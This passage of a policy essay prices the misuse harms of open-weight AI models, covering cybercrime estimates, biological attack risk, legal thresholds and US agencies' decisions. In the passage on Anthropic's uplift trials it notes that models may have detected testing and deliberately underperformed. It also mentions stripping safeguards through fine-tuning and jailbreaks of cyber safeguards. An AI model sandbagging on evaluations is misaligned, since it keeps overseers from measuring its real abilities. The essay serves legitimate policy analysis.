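They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, which comes to $80 billion. They then estimated the effect of public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in six of ten tries in the latest evaluation they cite, up from three in an April 2026 report. They assumed that this access would add 20% more phishing attempts and that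 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. The added harm from phishing is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year.

The last step is to multiply by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through an API has a factor of 1. The table shows the factors and the resulting harm for the $500 billion baseline and for both ends of its interval.

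| Type of release | Exposure factor | Added harm a year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | 1.00 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
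| Developer's own staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for open weights is above 1 because people who have the files can copy and fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Those are good reasons to expect more harm, but they don't imply exactly double the harm. Anterola and colleagues describe all the release factors as "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and nobody has measured them.

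Each 0.1 added to this guessed factor adds $6.8 billion a year to the estimated harm. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 2, open release would cause $13.6 billion more harm a year than a public API, rather than $67.9 billion more. The right comparison depends on what the developer would do if it couldn't publish the weights. Based on the table, open release adds $96.5 billion a year in harm if the developer would otherwise offer an API with safety filters, and about $135 billion if it would otherwise serve only vetted customers.

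The factor is also the same for every attacker, from petty fraudsters to foreign intelligence services, which is hard to believe. Most petty fraudsters would probably find a website easier to use than a large model that needs expensive hardware. A state could run the model privately, and would gain far more than a fraudster from hiding its requests from companies. Anterola and colleagues do vary the factor by attacker for vetted access, reasonably assuming that spies are better than amateurs at posing as legitimate customers.

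The calculation also doesn't account for the open models people already have, so it would greatly overstate the marginal risk of releasing a model that isn't well ahead of them.

### How much weight the $68 billion can bear

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the other inputs are uncertain too. They chose figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing and ordinary ransomware, but that share reflects how they divided the $500 billion and isn't an independent finding.

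The total also doesn't account for any help that AI gives to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from high-volume crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Spam filters and fraud detection already use AI heavily, so some reduction seems likely.

The success rate for the more sophisticated attacks on large companies is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues took their 60% figure from the simulated attack, but they got 8.4% when they multiplied separate estimates for each stage of an attack. Using the lower rate would cut the total to roughly $52 billion. That rate may well be more accurate, because a simulation that a model can attack repeatedly is probably easier to breach than a real company with staff watching its network.

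One choice lowers the estimate instead, because the calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, as if AI didn't help existing criminals succeed more often. If the 12% success rate for phishing applied to all 96 million attempts, losses would rise from $80 billion to $115.2 billion. AI would then add $35.2 billion, nearly twice the $19.2 billion in the published calculation. Attack volume could also grow much faster than assumed once criminals can automate whole attacks.

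Each of these changes alters the total by a few times at most, but the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. Even at the lowest baseline, their guesses would have to be more than 13 times too high for this claim to be wrong. Their figures for open weights don't support a claim that strong. An analyst could use them to illustrate a calculation, but not to tell a minister that publishing a particular model would cost $136 billion.

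### Why there is no figure for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning through obtaining materials to release and avoiding detection. The attacker's chance of success is again the product of the chances of success at each stage. The formula still works here, but they decided that the evidence was too limited.

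For cybercrime, researchers can check every term in a damage estimate against counts of software flaws, reports of break-ins and surveys of victims. For biological attacks, experts can still estimate the terms, but they have no records to check their estimates against. Sophisticated attacks in modern times are so rare that the yearly number is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate for a complete attack, and the number of deaths is hypothetical.

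Existing tests of AI don't fill the gap, because they mostly cover the early stages. Models now score close to the maximum on some tests of planning, but far fewer tests cover the later stages, where an attacker needs equipment and hands-on skill. Anthropic has run trials closer to the whole process, comparing experts who had a model's help with experts who didn't. Scores were 1.82 times as high with one model and 1.97 times with its successor, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. The models may also have detected that they were being tested and performed below their ability.

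Anterola and colleagues argue that as long as the physical stages of an attack remain very difficult, a great deal of help with planning may not substantially raise the overall chance of success. That is true of the absolute chance, but expected harm can still rise substantially. In a hypothetical case, one group a year tries to start an epidemic that would kill a million people. It has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing everything else, so the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance of correct planning to 100%, the overall chance of success would rise only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the expected toll would double to 100 deaths a year.

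The physical stages may not stay difficult either. Anterola and colleagues point to laboratory robots, automated experiments and AI tools for biological design, which could let computers supply the practical skills these stages require. They also note that an attacker may have several ways through a stage, so guarding one route well gives less protection than it seems to.

At a minimum, governments would need a large panel of specialists to estimate each stage separately, with and without AI, using a method that all the main companies accept. A research consortium is working on this. Its results would still be opinions, but a government could at least see how much they differed.

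### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have acted without better estimates. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to manage catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, a risk is catastrophic under these laws if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

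The two halves of that definition aren't equivalent at official values. Fifty deaths come to $660 million at the Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a statistical life, $13.2 million, and to $710 million at the current value of $14.2 million. Reaching the $1 billion property threshold would require a value of $20 million per death. Fifty people with injuries in the department's "serious" category come to about $75 million, less than a tenth of that threshold.

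This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the full cost of an attack can far exceed the value of the lives lost. Legislators may also think that AI companies should take more care to protect people than property. But because the two limits are separate, the definition can include one attack and exclude another that costs far more. An attack that killed 40 people and caused $900 million in damage would fall below both limits, although its total cost would be nearly $1.5 billion. One that seriously injured 51 people and damaged nothing would count as catastrophic at a cost of $76 million.

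The California limit on damage applies to each incident separately. If an open model helped fraudsters steal $10,000 from each of a million people, the loss would be $10 billion, but no single theft would come near the limit. Most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate is spread across many incidents in this way. They still use $1 billion a year as a reference point, but acknowledge that the law does not measure annual totals.

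A yearly limit of $1 billion would be very strict, because it is only 0.2% of the cybercrime baseline. With an exposure factor of 2, a developer could publish weights only if the same model on a public API would add less than $500 million in harm a year, or 0.1% of existing cybercrime. The harm done through email would exceed the limit many times over. Officials can use a limit on harm alone to decide which models to examine closely, but not to judge whether a release is worth its risks, because it leaves out the model's benefits.

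SB 53 requires developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and penalises a company that fails to follow its own plan. It doesn't use its threshold to forbid any release, open or closed.

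## What would an analysis with prices in it look like?

An analyst could already do a complete cost-benefit analysis of a restriction on open weights, using official values and published estimates where they exist and explicit guesses elsewhere. Suppose the US government bans developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. The rule costs $2 billion a year in lost benefits and compliance, and is meant to prevent an attack, aided by an open model, that would kill 10,000 people.

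### An attack that kills 10,000 people

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the rule | $2 billion | Assumed |
| Deaths in one attack | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | Sourced (official US value for 2025) |
| Effectiveness | 25% | Assumed |

At the Department of Transportation's current VSL, 10,000 deaths amount to a loss of $142 billion. Dividing the cost of the rule by this loss gives the fall in the yearly probability of an attack at which the rule breaks even:

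**required fall = $2 billion ÷ $142 billion = 1.4 percentage points**

A rule that removes a quarter of the risk can achieve this only if the risk is at least four times as large to begin with. The yearly probability without the rule would have to be 5.6%, or one attack more than three times as deadly as September 11 about every 18 years.

The table shows the same calculation with the department's 2023 value, and with both values doubled to allow for a terrorism premium.

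| VSL | Loss from one attack | Required fall in yearly probability | Yearly probability needed at 25% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.2 million (2023) | $132 billion | 1.52 points | 6.1% |
| $14.2 million (2025) | $142 billion | 1.41 points | 5.6% |
| $26.4 million (2023, doubled) | $264 billion | 0.76 points | 3.0% |
| $28.4 million (2025, doubled) | $284 billion | 0.70 points | 2.8% |

These losses include only deaths. If injuries, property damage and lost output cost as much again, the total loss at the ordinary VSL equals the loss from deaths alone at the doubled VSL. That would not be unusual, since LaTourrette and Willis found in their study of the border rule that deaths made up between 20% and nearly 70% of all terrorism losses, depending on how they priced casualties.

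### The odds that forecasters give

There is no record to check the 5.6% against, but some researchers have asked experts for the odds of a biological attack. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, though most participants hadn't expected AI to do so until after 2030.

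An epidemic on that scale is at least ten times as deadly as the attack in the example. At $14.2 million per death, the loss is at least $1.42 trillion, and the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability by 0.14 percentage points. If the rule is 25% effective, open models would have to add 0.56 points to the risk for it to break even. The experts' two medians differ by 1.2 points. If open models account for all of that difference, the rule's benefits are about twice its costs, though some of the difference would presumably come from closed models.

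A later trial measured how much language models helped people with laboratory work. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The generalists had predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason not to rely on the experts alone.

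In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk from individuals and very small groups by multiplying the number of people with the right skills by the share who would try, their chances of success, and the deaths if an epidemic took off. Righetti then considered future AI systems that could coach many more science graduates through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, such systems would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

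Righetti valued the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At the current value of a statistical life, those deaths come to $170 billion, so a $2 billion rule would have to remove only 1.2% of the added risk to break even. The median estimate from eleven reviewers was lower, at 8,000 deaths a year with AI. With their numbers, the rule would have to remove 2.3% of the added risk.

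Either percentage makes the restriction look like an easy decision, but Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 figure is the median of the simulations, and a cost-benefit analysis needs the mean. If the distribution is lognormal, a common choice for losses with rare extremes, a range that wide implies a mean about four times the median. The median may therefore understate expected harm even if every input is right. Righetti's figures also cover AI in general, not only open-weight models.

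### Frequent losses from cybercrime

If the same $2 billion rule is meant to prevent fraud and ransomware, the VSL hardly matters, because these crimes mostly take money. They are also so common that the analyst can ask what share of the damage the rule would have to prevent, rather than how likely an attack is. If Americans bear a quarter of the estimated $500 billion in cybercrime damage worldwide, they lose $125 billion. The table shows the share the rule would have to prevent for that baseline, for both ends of its 90% interval, and for the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024.

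| Yearly damage to Americans | Share the rule must prevent | Share open models must add, at 25% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| $16.6 billion (reported to the FBI) | 12% | 48% |
| $25 billion (low estimate) | 8% | 32% |
| $125 billion (central estimate) | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| $250 billion (high estimate) | 0.8% | 3.2% |

Under the central estimate, the models that the rule would keep private would have to add $8 billion a year to American losses. The number of victims may be easier to judge. The FBI's total came from 859,532 complaints (cited by Anterola and colleagues), so the average reported loss was about $19,300. The rule would have to prevent about 104,000 cases of that size every year.

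If open release does twice as much harm as a public API, as Anterola and colleagues guessed, the extra damage to Americans would be about $17 billion a year, and the rule would have to remove 12% of it. If the ratio were 1.2 instead of 2, the extra damage would be $3.4 billion and the rule would have to remove 59%.

Recent work shows that open models can help with more than phishing emails. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this has a short period when every Firefox user is vulnerable.

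Defenders use the same models, so an analyst should subtract any protection they would lose from the benefit of a restriction. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Neither quantified the effect, so the table omits it.

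### What users would lose

The $2 billion cost is an assumption, but research on the value of open models gives some idea of whether it is reasonable. The most relevant study, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. It calculates what users of open models would pay if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would rise by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year in a world market of about $35 billion.

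The increase is small because open models handled only about a fifth of the traffic and often had cheap closed substitutes. Nagle and Yue did not count models that people run on their own machines, customised versions, or research that builds on open weights, which are the uses advocates of openness care about most.

They also left out how open models hold down the prices of closed ones. Closed models took more than 95% of the spending on OpenRouter. If that share holds for the whole market, a 10% rise in closed-model prices without competition from open models would cost customers about $3.3 billion more a year. Most of that would be a transfer from customers to AI companies rather than a loss to society, and American agencies are supposed to report transfers separately from costs. Part of the $350 million to $1.23 billion is also a transfer.

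The study's best-known figure is much larger. MIT Sloan reported that a better choice of models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year. Nagle and Yue got this number by identifying, for each week, the closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a higher test score, then simulating a move of all their users to the rival. But users weren't making these savings in 2025, so a restriction would not have taken them away. Some users had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability or having a large company to hold responsible. Others could have saved money by switching to a newer closed model. If an analyst used the study's exact figure, $24.8 billion, as the cost of the rule, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability of the 10,000-death attack by 17 percentage points to justify that cost.

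Users may have started to switch since then. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports a later snapshot in which open models handled 69.1% of the traffic that OpenRouter could classify. If the value of open models grew in proportion, it would now be between $1.2 billion and $4.3 billion a year. This adjustment is rough, because OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily and the whole market has grown too. The assumed $2 billion is within that range, but it may be too high for a rule that covers only future models, because people could keep using the open models they already have.

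Some advocates instead use estimates for open-source software, which are far larger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2021 European Commission study that put the gain to the EU economy at €65 billion to €95 billion a year, and a 2024 econometric study that put the long-run contribution at about 2.2% of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, 2.2% is $660 billion. These studies measure the value of software that has spread through almost every industry over decades, which a rule about a few new AI models would not remove. *Beyond the Binary* treats them only as a sign that open models might bring similar gains, and notes that direct evidence is limited.

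Some of this research also has sponsors or authors with an interest in openness. Nagle holds posts at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) discloses that Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, commissioned the foundation's review of the economic effects of open-source AI. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the low estimate of what users would lose is, if anything, more believable from an author with ties to open source.

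### What one country's restriction would achieve

How much the rule achieves depends largely on how soon a foreign developer publishes something comparable.

Researchers have measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability from January 2026, and in October it put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months.

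*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

The gap limits what one country can achieve. Suppose an American company is about to publish a model as good as the best closed one, and a Chinese company will publish its equal in four months. The rule delays open access to that level of ability by four months. If each generation of models causes harm evenly over a year before a better one replaces it, the rule blocks a third of the harm from open models. If a quarter of that third would have happened anyway through closed models, effectiveness falls to 25%, the figure in the example. The table shows the result for other delays.

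| Time until a comparable foreign open model appears | Effectiveness | Yearly probability needed for the 10,000-death attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No probability is high enough |
| 1 month | 6% | 23% |
| 4 months | 25% | 5.6% |
| 7 months | 44% | 3.2% |
| A year or more | 75% | 1.9% |

The length of the delay comes from a source, but the one-year life of a generation and the share of harm that would continue through closed models are guesses. The assumption that harm is spread evenly over the year may also be wrong. An ability to find software flaws is probably most dangerous when it is new and defenders haven't yet fixed the flaws. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so the months the rule adds could be worth more than their share of the year.

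A four-month delay is also a high estimate of the rule's effect, because it assumes that American companies would otherwise publish models as good as their best closed ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Eleven days earlier, the Chinese company Alibaba had published a model that scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be about equal. Either way, a rule that stopped OpenAI's release would have kept little or no general ability from anyone. By April 2026, another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, had reached 151.6.

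In July, Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3, which was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. A day later, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest American closed models, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. With foreign models this strong, an American rule would achieve little unless American developers were about to publish something better or Chinese developers also held back. Some Chinese developers may hold back, since Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues.

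Foreign substitutes also lower the cost of the rule, since a hospital can download a Chinese model as easily as a criminal can. An analyst who lowers the rule's estimated effectiveness because of substitutes but leaves the cost at $2 billion will make the rule look worse than it is. Substitutes would probably reduce the benefit by a larger share than the cost, though, because fraudsters probably worry less than banks do about where a model comes from. Nagle and Yue list distrust of foreign models among the possible reasons why customers don't switch to cheaper ones.

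Suppose that $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost is lost benefits, and that half of the affected users are content with a foreign model. The cost then falls to $1.25 billion, and the yearly probability needed at 25% effectiveness falls from 5.6% to 3.5%. If the delay is only one month, the probability needed is still 14%.

### Which input moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the original example, where the rule needed a yearly probability of 5.6%. The VSL range comes from the US health department. The cost range runs from Nagle and Yue's low estimate to the high end of the rough update. The other two ranges are illustrative.

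| Input | Range | Yearly probability needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL | $21.5 million to $6.6 million | 3.7% to 12% | 3 times |
| Cost of the rule | $350 million to $4.3 billion | 1.0% to 12% | 12 times |
| Effectiveness | 75% to 6% | 1.9% to 23% | 12 times |
| Deaths in one attack | 100,000 to 1,000 | 0.56% to 56% | 100 times |

The number of deaths matters most, and the actual probability of an attack is about as uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of about 85. The VSL matters least, even though it has been studied extensively. The cost of the rule is also much less certain than in the border study, where LaTourrette and Willis found that the cost changed the break-even point by about a factor of two.

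The rule's effectiveness has a narrower range of plausible values than the death toll, but it alone can determine whether the rule is justified. If a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model on the same day, the rule prevents nothing, and neither a higher VSL nor a deadlier attack would justify it. An agency with a limited research budget would therefore learn more from studying foreign releases than from another survey about the value of life. It can also observe those releases directly, whereas a better estimate of the chance of an epidemic would still be based on opinion.

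### What an analyst could defend to a reviewer

A rule that costs $2 billion a year would exceed the $1 billion threshold at which Circular A-4 calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty. An economist at OIRA would probably accept the official VSL and the arithmetic without much argument. The measured gap between open and closed models is defensible too, if the analyst uses a gap measured on cyber tests for cyber harms and doesn't assume it applies to biology. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

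An analysis could reasonably start its cost estimate from Nagle and Yue's range of $350 million to $1.23 billion and list what that range leaves out. The range covers the whole world, so an analyst who counts only American victims should also count only American users. The reviewer should reject the $24.8 billion and 2.2% of GDP figures, because neither measures what this rule would take away. The analysis could include the factor of two for open weights only if it states that the factor is an assumption and also reports a result using a lower factor.

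The analyst could defend a conditional claim, though not a single figure for net benefits. If open models add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 Americans, a $2 billion rule breaks even if it is about 12% effective. Under the assumptions behind the delay table, the rule would have to keep comparable weights out of circulation for about two months to be that effective. A reviewer who disagrees can say whether the 1.2 points or the two months is wrong.

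The reviewer would also ask about alternatives. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. They put the risk at 0.4% if governments also required closed weights for frontier models, companies protected those models against jailbreaking, and sellers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. At the current VSL, that reduction is worth at least $12 billion a year, but this is the value of all the measures combined.

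The analyst should therefore credit the rule only with the risk it removes after screening is in place. If screening alone cut the risk that open models add from 1.2 points to 0.4, the rule would have to be 35% effective to break even. It would then have to keep comparable weights out of circulation for nearly six months, longer than the average four-month gap in general ability.

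## Why did the US analyses not recommend restrictions?

Neither NTIA in 2024 nor the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2025 tried to price misuse harms in this way before leaving open weights unrestricted. Both agencies gave reasons, but neither explained how much each one influenced the decision. Five explanations are plausible. The evidence of added harm may have been too weak, or supporters of a restriction may have had the burden of proof. Officials may have given little weight to harms that nobody had priced, or doubted that a restriction would work. Finally, law and politics may have favoured openness whatever the analysis showed.

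Governments have restricted some models, and an explanation that would also have ruled out those restrictions can't be the whole reason why officials left open weights alone. The bureau's January 2025 rule put controls on closed weights, and the EU imposed duties on the largest models, open or closed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use either of two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as Khawam recounts. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's stated concern was a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

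### Was the evidence too weak?

NTIA said it had too little evidence to justify restrictions, and in mid-2024 it had good reason to say so. Tests had not shown that models helped attackers more than the internet did, and Kapoor and colleagues had found the research on several kinds of misuse too limited to establish any marginal risk. NTIA couldn't tell whether open models helped attackers more than defenders, or whether they caused more discrimination than they helped researchers find. A ban at that point would have had fairly certain drawbacks and very uncertain benefits.

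But the same evidence didn't support openness either. NTIA also found it insufficient to rule out restrictions permanently, and Kapoor and colleagues called for research to test the "theoretical benefits and risks" of open models. If the evidence could not settle the question either way, something else must have decided it.

More studies of released models might not have helped much. A restriction can affect only future models, and NTIA acknowledged that studies of released models offer relatively little support for judgements about future ones.

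The export rule is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the bureau required licences for closed weights without publishing any estimate of the harm. The bureau was concerned with a more dangerous generation of models than the one NTIA had studied, but it exempted open models of that generation too.

### Who had to prove the case

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on what officials do by default. NTIA wrote that limits on access to models would burden the open-weight ecosystem and "should require significant evidence of risk", but it didn't ask developers for significant evidence of benefit before they published. It said its approach followed longstanding US policies that support wide access to digital technology, and noted that the government has tended to leave new technologies to the market.

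There is a good case for this default. In a free society, people can usually publish what they like unless the government shows a reason to stop them, and agencies must be able to defend the reasoning behind their rules in court. A loose standard of proof would also let officials restrict almost any new technology by describing a disaster it might cause.

The amount of proof officials require before restricting models should depend on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose that wrongly restricting a class of models would cost $1 billion, and wrongly allowing it would cost $10 billion. If *p* is the probability that the models are dangerous enough to restrict, the expected cost of allowing them is *p* × $10 billion and the expected cost of restricting them is (1 − *p*) × $1 billion. Restricting them is better when *p* is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the two costs were swapped, officials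 would need to be about 91% sure. NTIA didn't compare the two mistakes, so nobody can tell whether its demand for significant evidence was too strict or too lenient.

Some critics would put more of the burden on developers. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called bans on open models a terrible idea, but argued that companies should have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. Tse and colleagues would be more cautious with open models and set lower warning levels for them.

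This explanation fits the difference between US and EU policy well. The EU made testing and risk reduction the default for the largest models, even though its evidence of harm was no better than NTIA's.

It fits American policy less well. Under the January 2025 rule, the bureau would normally have refused licences to send closed weights to most countries, which put the burden on the exporter to prove that a transfer was safe. American officials haven't required the same proof from companies that want to publish weights.

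### Did the missing price matter?

Officials may also have given more weight to benefits they could picture than to harms nobody had measured. NTIA's wording gives this some support. In its summary, NTIA stated as fact that open models "decentralize AI market control" and let people use AI without sharing their data, but wrote that publishing weights "could also engender harms". NTIA was more careful in the body of the report, where it wrote that the benefits for competition were not fully clear and that the net benefit to AI research might be limited.

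The problem with this explanation is that hardly any of the benefits were given a monetary value either. NTIA gave one large figure for ordinary open-source software, but no figure for the benefits of publishing weights. If missing figures had counted against a harm, they should have counted against the benefits too.

Governments also impose restrictions without pricing the harm they want to prevent. The European Commission proposed the AI Act even though it listed safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable" and had priced the costs at hundreds of millions of euros. British officials preferred an option whose priced costs exceeded its priced benefits by £351 million. Neither comparison is perfect, because requiring companies to test and document their products is much milder than forbidding publication and needs less justification. But the American controls on closed weights were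 not mild, and the government imposed them without pricing the harm either.

The explanation is more plausible in a weaker form, in which the usual preference for openness went unchallenged because no estimate showed how much harm waiting was likely to cause. A credible estimate of several billion dollars a year might have changed that, but we can't check because no US agency has published one.

### Would a restriction have worked?

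NTIA thought a restriction's effectiveness would depend "in significant part on international alignment", because other countries could go on publishing similar models. It also expected that the most effective protection would often come at a later stage, through measures such as better phishing filters, moderation by websites and controls on dangerous materials. Spending on filters helps against every model, including those criminals have already downloaded.

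Others are more pessimistic about restrictions. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access. It adds that such controls would probably stifle American innovation without effectively reducing risks from abroad, and would do little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a defence of open release, argues that the government should abandon export controls that miss their aims and have serious unintended consequences. It recommends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

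The June 2026 directive seems to partly support the pessimists, because the releases that followed it show that customers had alternatives. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised borderless access, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model that it had built on one of Alibaba's. But the directive can't have caused Z.AI to build GLM-5.2, because training a large model takes much longer than a day. The releases also don't show that the alternatives were as good, and AISI's tests suggest that Chinese open models were still several months behind on cyber tasks.

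The objection was also weaker in 2024, when NTIA relied on it, than it is in 2026. At the time, American companies, especially Meta, published many of the leading open models, and some Chinese laboratories were borrowing from their designs, so a US restriction would have kept more out of circulation than it would now.

The bureau issued a rule controlling closed models, including foreign ones, despite doubts about enforcement. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn argued that the bureau's use of rules that reach foreign companies had far outpaced its ability to enforce them. The firm was unsure whether foreign developers would even learn that the rule applied to them.

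Open weights are still harder to control. A company can guard a closed model's files, but a restriction on publishing weights has to work before the first download. NTIA was right to treat this as a serious problem. But it needed at least a rough estimate of how much harm a restriction would prevent, because a measure that prevents a tenth of a large harm can be worthwhile if it imposes little burden. NTIA itself noted that targeted restrictions might be less burdensome than broad ones.

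### Law, mandate and industrial policy

The remaining explanation is that American officials would have reached the same decision whatever the analysis found. The US Constitution protects publishing unusually strongly. Some courts have treated open-source software as speech, and commenters told NTIA that the same protection should cover weights. Judges are particularly suspicious of rules that require people to get the government's permission before publishing. A control on closed weights is easier to defend because the company isn't trying to communicate anything to the public.

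The law is not settled, however. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech at all. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that a training program produces and nobody can read. Vagle still argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, which suggests that a carefully designed system could be lawful.

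The bureau's practice of not regulating published technology also has an exception. US export regulations cover certain files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun, even after someone has posted them online. Officials could have sought a similar exception for some model weights, although it would probably have been challenged in court.

NTIA's instructions also leaned slightly towards openness. President Biden's order stressed maximising the benefits of open-weight models while managing their risks. It asked for policy recommendations and did not exclude restrictions. NTIA mentioned export law and an act of Congress as possible ways to impose restrictions but didn't examine the legal authority in detail, which made it easier to recommend keeping restrictions as an option than to recommend imposing them.

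Industrial policy explains the US position in 2026 better than the one in 2024. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. In 2026, the White House's voluntary testing scheme left out American open-weight models. The White House hadn't commented on why, and Tech Brew described the reason as "a little murky". According to the Tech Policy Press commentary, a campaign by companies against possible controls on Chinese open models had "overshot its mark". By then the administration was openly promoting American open models as a strategic asset. The Just Security article warned that treating open-source AI as a form of national power could encourage a reckless arms race.

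There is no case on record in which an American agency found that a restriction would do more good than harm and the government refused to impose it. Without such a case, we can't confirm that analysis made no difference. But between 2024 and 2026, federal policy became more favourable to open models even as they became much better at cyberattacks. This could mean that industrial policy was driving the decision, or that officials thought foreign models had made an American restriction pointless.

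Of the five explanations, the burden of proof is the most convincing for 2024, because it explains why NTIA did not recommend restrictions when the evidence pointed in neither direction. The law helps explain why the burden was so much heavier for restricting publication than for restricting exports of closed weights.

### What waiting is worth

NTIA recommended gathering evidence before deciding on restrictions. Whether that was good advice depends partly on an argument from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop or preserve a piece of wild land. Nobody knows how much future generations will value the land, but people will learn more over time. If the authorities preserve the land now, they can still develop it later, but if they develop it and then learn that it was precious, they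 can't use what they have learned.

An analyst who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will therefore approve development too often. Preservation has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*, because it keeps a choice open until better information arrives. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The argument holds even if officials are not averse to risk and care only about average outcomes.

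The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Investors use a related idea when they put off building a factory until they know more about demand. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are connected.

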